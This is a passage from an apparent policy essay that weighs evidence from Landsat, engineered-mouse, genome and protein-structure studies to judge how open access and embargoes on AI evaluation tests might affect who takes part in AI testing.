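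One Chinese study used the images to investigate a parasitic disease spread by freshwater snails in Sichuan, a subject that Western scientists might never have chosen. On average, the summaries of newcomers' papers contained 2.49 words that were new to Landsat research, compared with 1.73 for earlier users. Nagaraj and colleagues give the difference as 38%, but these averages differ by about 44%. Because a new word is not necessarily a new idea, they also measured how closely the words were related in meaning. Newcomers' words were more likely to be related, as "snail", "infection" and "transmission" are.

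The satellite evidence is weaker on the variety of research than on the amount. The comparison of new study locations in richer and poorer countries did not use difference in differences, and Nagaraj and colleagues call its estimates descriptive rather than causal. Scientists in poorer countries might have published more about their own regions in the late 1990s even if images had stayed expensive. The mouse study compared new and familiar keywords within its main design, so it is better evidence that access itself widened the range of research.

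### Whether people need exclusivity to contribute

These studies mostly measure what happens after a resource exists. People who defend restrictions argue that fewer resources would exist if their creators had to share them immediately, because companies would have less reason to invest and academics might see rivals use their data to publish first.

Murray and colleagues include both sides of this argument in a simple model. One researcher makes a discovery, and a second turns it into something valuable. The first stage is worth

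Π₁ = pA(pV − ψ − w) − w

Here p is the chance of success at each stage, V is the value of the finished product, and w is a researcher's wage. A is the chance that someone suitable takes up the discovery, and ψ is the value that openness transfers from the first stage to the second. Openness raises ψ, which discourages the first researcher. It also raises A, because more people know about the discovery and can use it.

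Suppose, using invented values, that p = 0.5, V = 100 and w = 5, that a restricted discovery has a 40% chance of finding a user, and that nothing goes to the second stage (ψ = 0). The first stage is then worth 4. If openness transfers 10 to the second stage but doubles the chance of finding a user to 80%, the first stage's value rises to 9. If the chance rises only to 45%, the value falls from 4 to about 2.9. Whether openness makes the first stage more valuable therefore depends on how many potential users the restrictions were keeping away.

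The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. But they opened the mice only to academics, who build careers on publications and citations, so the result is much weaker evidence about companies that hope to sell what they make. Some academics had also benefited from scarcity, since developers of Cre-lox mice often asked for co-authorship in exchange for a mouse.

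The genome example offers stronger support for exclusivity. Celera entered the race in 1998, planning to make money from its data. The public project then moved its target from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. Celera may therefore have reduced the use of its genes by restricting them, while making the whole genome available sooner by competing. Williams does not try to determine which effect was larger. She suggests that a lump-sum reward, such as a public payment to Celera for releasing the genes, might have been better than restrictions. An institute could similarly pay a company for a good set of test questions instead of letting it sell access to them.

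Scientists lose some credit when a rival finishes first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, an archive where scientists deposit their results, to identify teams racing to work out the structure of the same protein. Teams that came second received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. However, Hill and Stein (2023) estimated in a draft of the paper that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. A researcher who shares a half-finished AI test takes a similar risk, though probably a smaller one if a public record shows that she wrote it.

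Competition can also reduce quality. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising protein structures attracted more competition, and that scientists completed them faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first. Improving the poor structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, counting from the archive's start in 1971.

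An embargo, a period in which only the contributor may publish from shared data, might reduce this rush. Hill and Stein measured the effects of competition, not embargoes, but their results make this plausible. An embargo would not help when two teams are independently racing to produce the same data. Journals could reduce the pressure without restricting access by giving more credit to careful work that is published second.

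The Human Genome Project made contribution a requirement. From 1996, its laboratories had to publish new sequences within 24 hours, whereas an earlier American policy had allowed six months. Laboratories expected that breaking the rule would hurt their next grant application. The project finished in 2003, so laboratories could contribute a great deal under near-immediate release, at least when a funder was paying for the work. Volunteers have no grant to lose, and credit alone may not persuade many people to share. Nagaraj and colleagues note that scientists rarely share data and that studies disagree about whether those who do get more citations.

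I think a short embargo on AI tests is defensible when an unpaid contributor wants time to publish the first results, but it should be much shorter than Celera's two years. If each year of restriction means a year of lost research, which is consistent with Williams's results, even a one-year embargo could outlast the models the contributor tested.

### Evidence from AI testing

Most figures on participation in AI testing are counts, which cannot show what an access rule caused. The number of contributors to Inspect rose steeply between 2024 and 2026, but the software was open throughout, and interest in testing AI was growing generally. Reuel and colleagues found that models are rarely tested a second time on the same benchmark, but that could be because others lacked access, money or interest.

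Other research describes unequal access without measuring its effect on participation. Adan and colleagues recorded which institutes ran the Network's joint tests, and Singh and colleagues estimated how much leaderboard data each company received. None of this work follows evaluators through a change in access and compares them with a group whose access stayed the same, so it provides no causal evidence of how access affects who takes part.

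Researchers could do such a study with Inspect Evals, which switched to a public register of tests on 8 May 2026. They could compare the number of first-time contributors before and after that date with the same figures for another open collection whose rules did not change. The comparison matters because AI tools are making it easier to write code for any collection. Researchers would have to count new tests and repairs separately, since the switch affected them in opposite ways. They would also need to check where contributors worked, or they could mistake more submissions from the same few laboratories for wider participation.

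A developer whose researcher access programme had more qualified applicants than places could produce stronger evidence by choosing among them by lottery and later comparing the winners with the losers. Random selection would make the two groups similar, without having to assume that they would otherwise have followed the same trend. If 30% of the losers published a safety study within a year, the comparison would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% among the winners, and about 350 in each group to detect a rise to 40%. One company's programme may be too small for that, but several companies could pool their results.

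Such a study should also record what people worked on and whether they had tested models before. A programme could double the number of papers without bringing in anyone new, by helping experienced evaluators publish more.

### Computing costs and tests that wear out

Free access to an AI test often removes only a small part of the cost of using it. Twenty runs of the British institute's Zero Energy test with GPT-6 Astra cost about $8,600 in computing. If the institute also charged $1,000 for access, dropping that fee would cut the total by only about 10%. By comparison, the price of Landsat images fell by 43%, and scientists could also share them for free. Waiving a small fee would therefore probably not increase participation as much, and those who do respond may be the ones who already have computing power. Grants for computing would probably do more for a laboratory in Nairobi. The Landsat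 results are a better guide for tests of written questions that run on an ordinary computer, because access is a larger part of their cost.

Test questions also differ from mice, genes and satellite images because they become less useful through contamination, which happens when models train on them. A laboratory can breed more mice, and studying a forest in a Landsat image leaves the image as useful as before. Suppose that publishing a private test set would triple the number of studies each year but shorten the set's useful life from four years to one. The set would then support a quarter fewer studies in total. Publishing it would still be worthwhile if the early studies found serious mistakes, or if the institute could replace the questions cheaply.

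The four studies are therefore most relevant to testing software, which many people can use without spoiling it. They also apply fairly well to old test logs that contain no hazardous material or questions still in use. They are a poor guide to private question sets, and a worse one to material that could help an attacker, because none of the researchers had to weigh the benefit of more papers against the risk of more misuse.

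Unreleased models are a different case. One evaluator's work does not use up a model, but it takes the developer's staff time and computing, so a developer cannot support a hundred evaluators in the same week before release. The benefits of opening access to the mice also grew over several years, and a model may be off the market by then, though software and methods can keep attracting new users.

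The variety of research may depend on how much freedom researchers have once they get access. Scientists who bought Landsat images could study any place they liked and change their plans partway through. If institutes hosted dangerous test environments themselves, researchers would need permission for each study. The host might approve many new users and still get a narrow range of research if it preferred proposals that resembled its own work.
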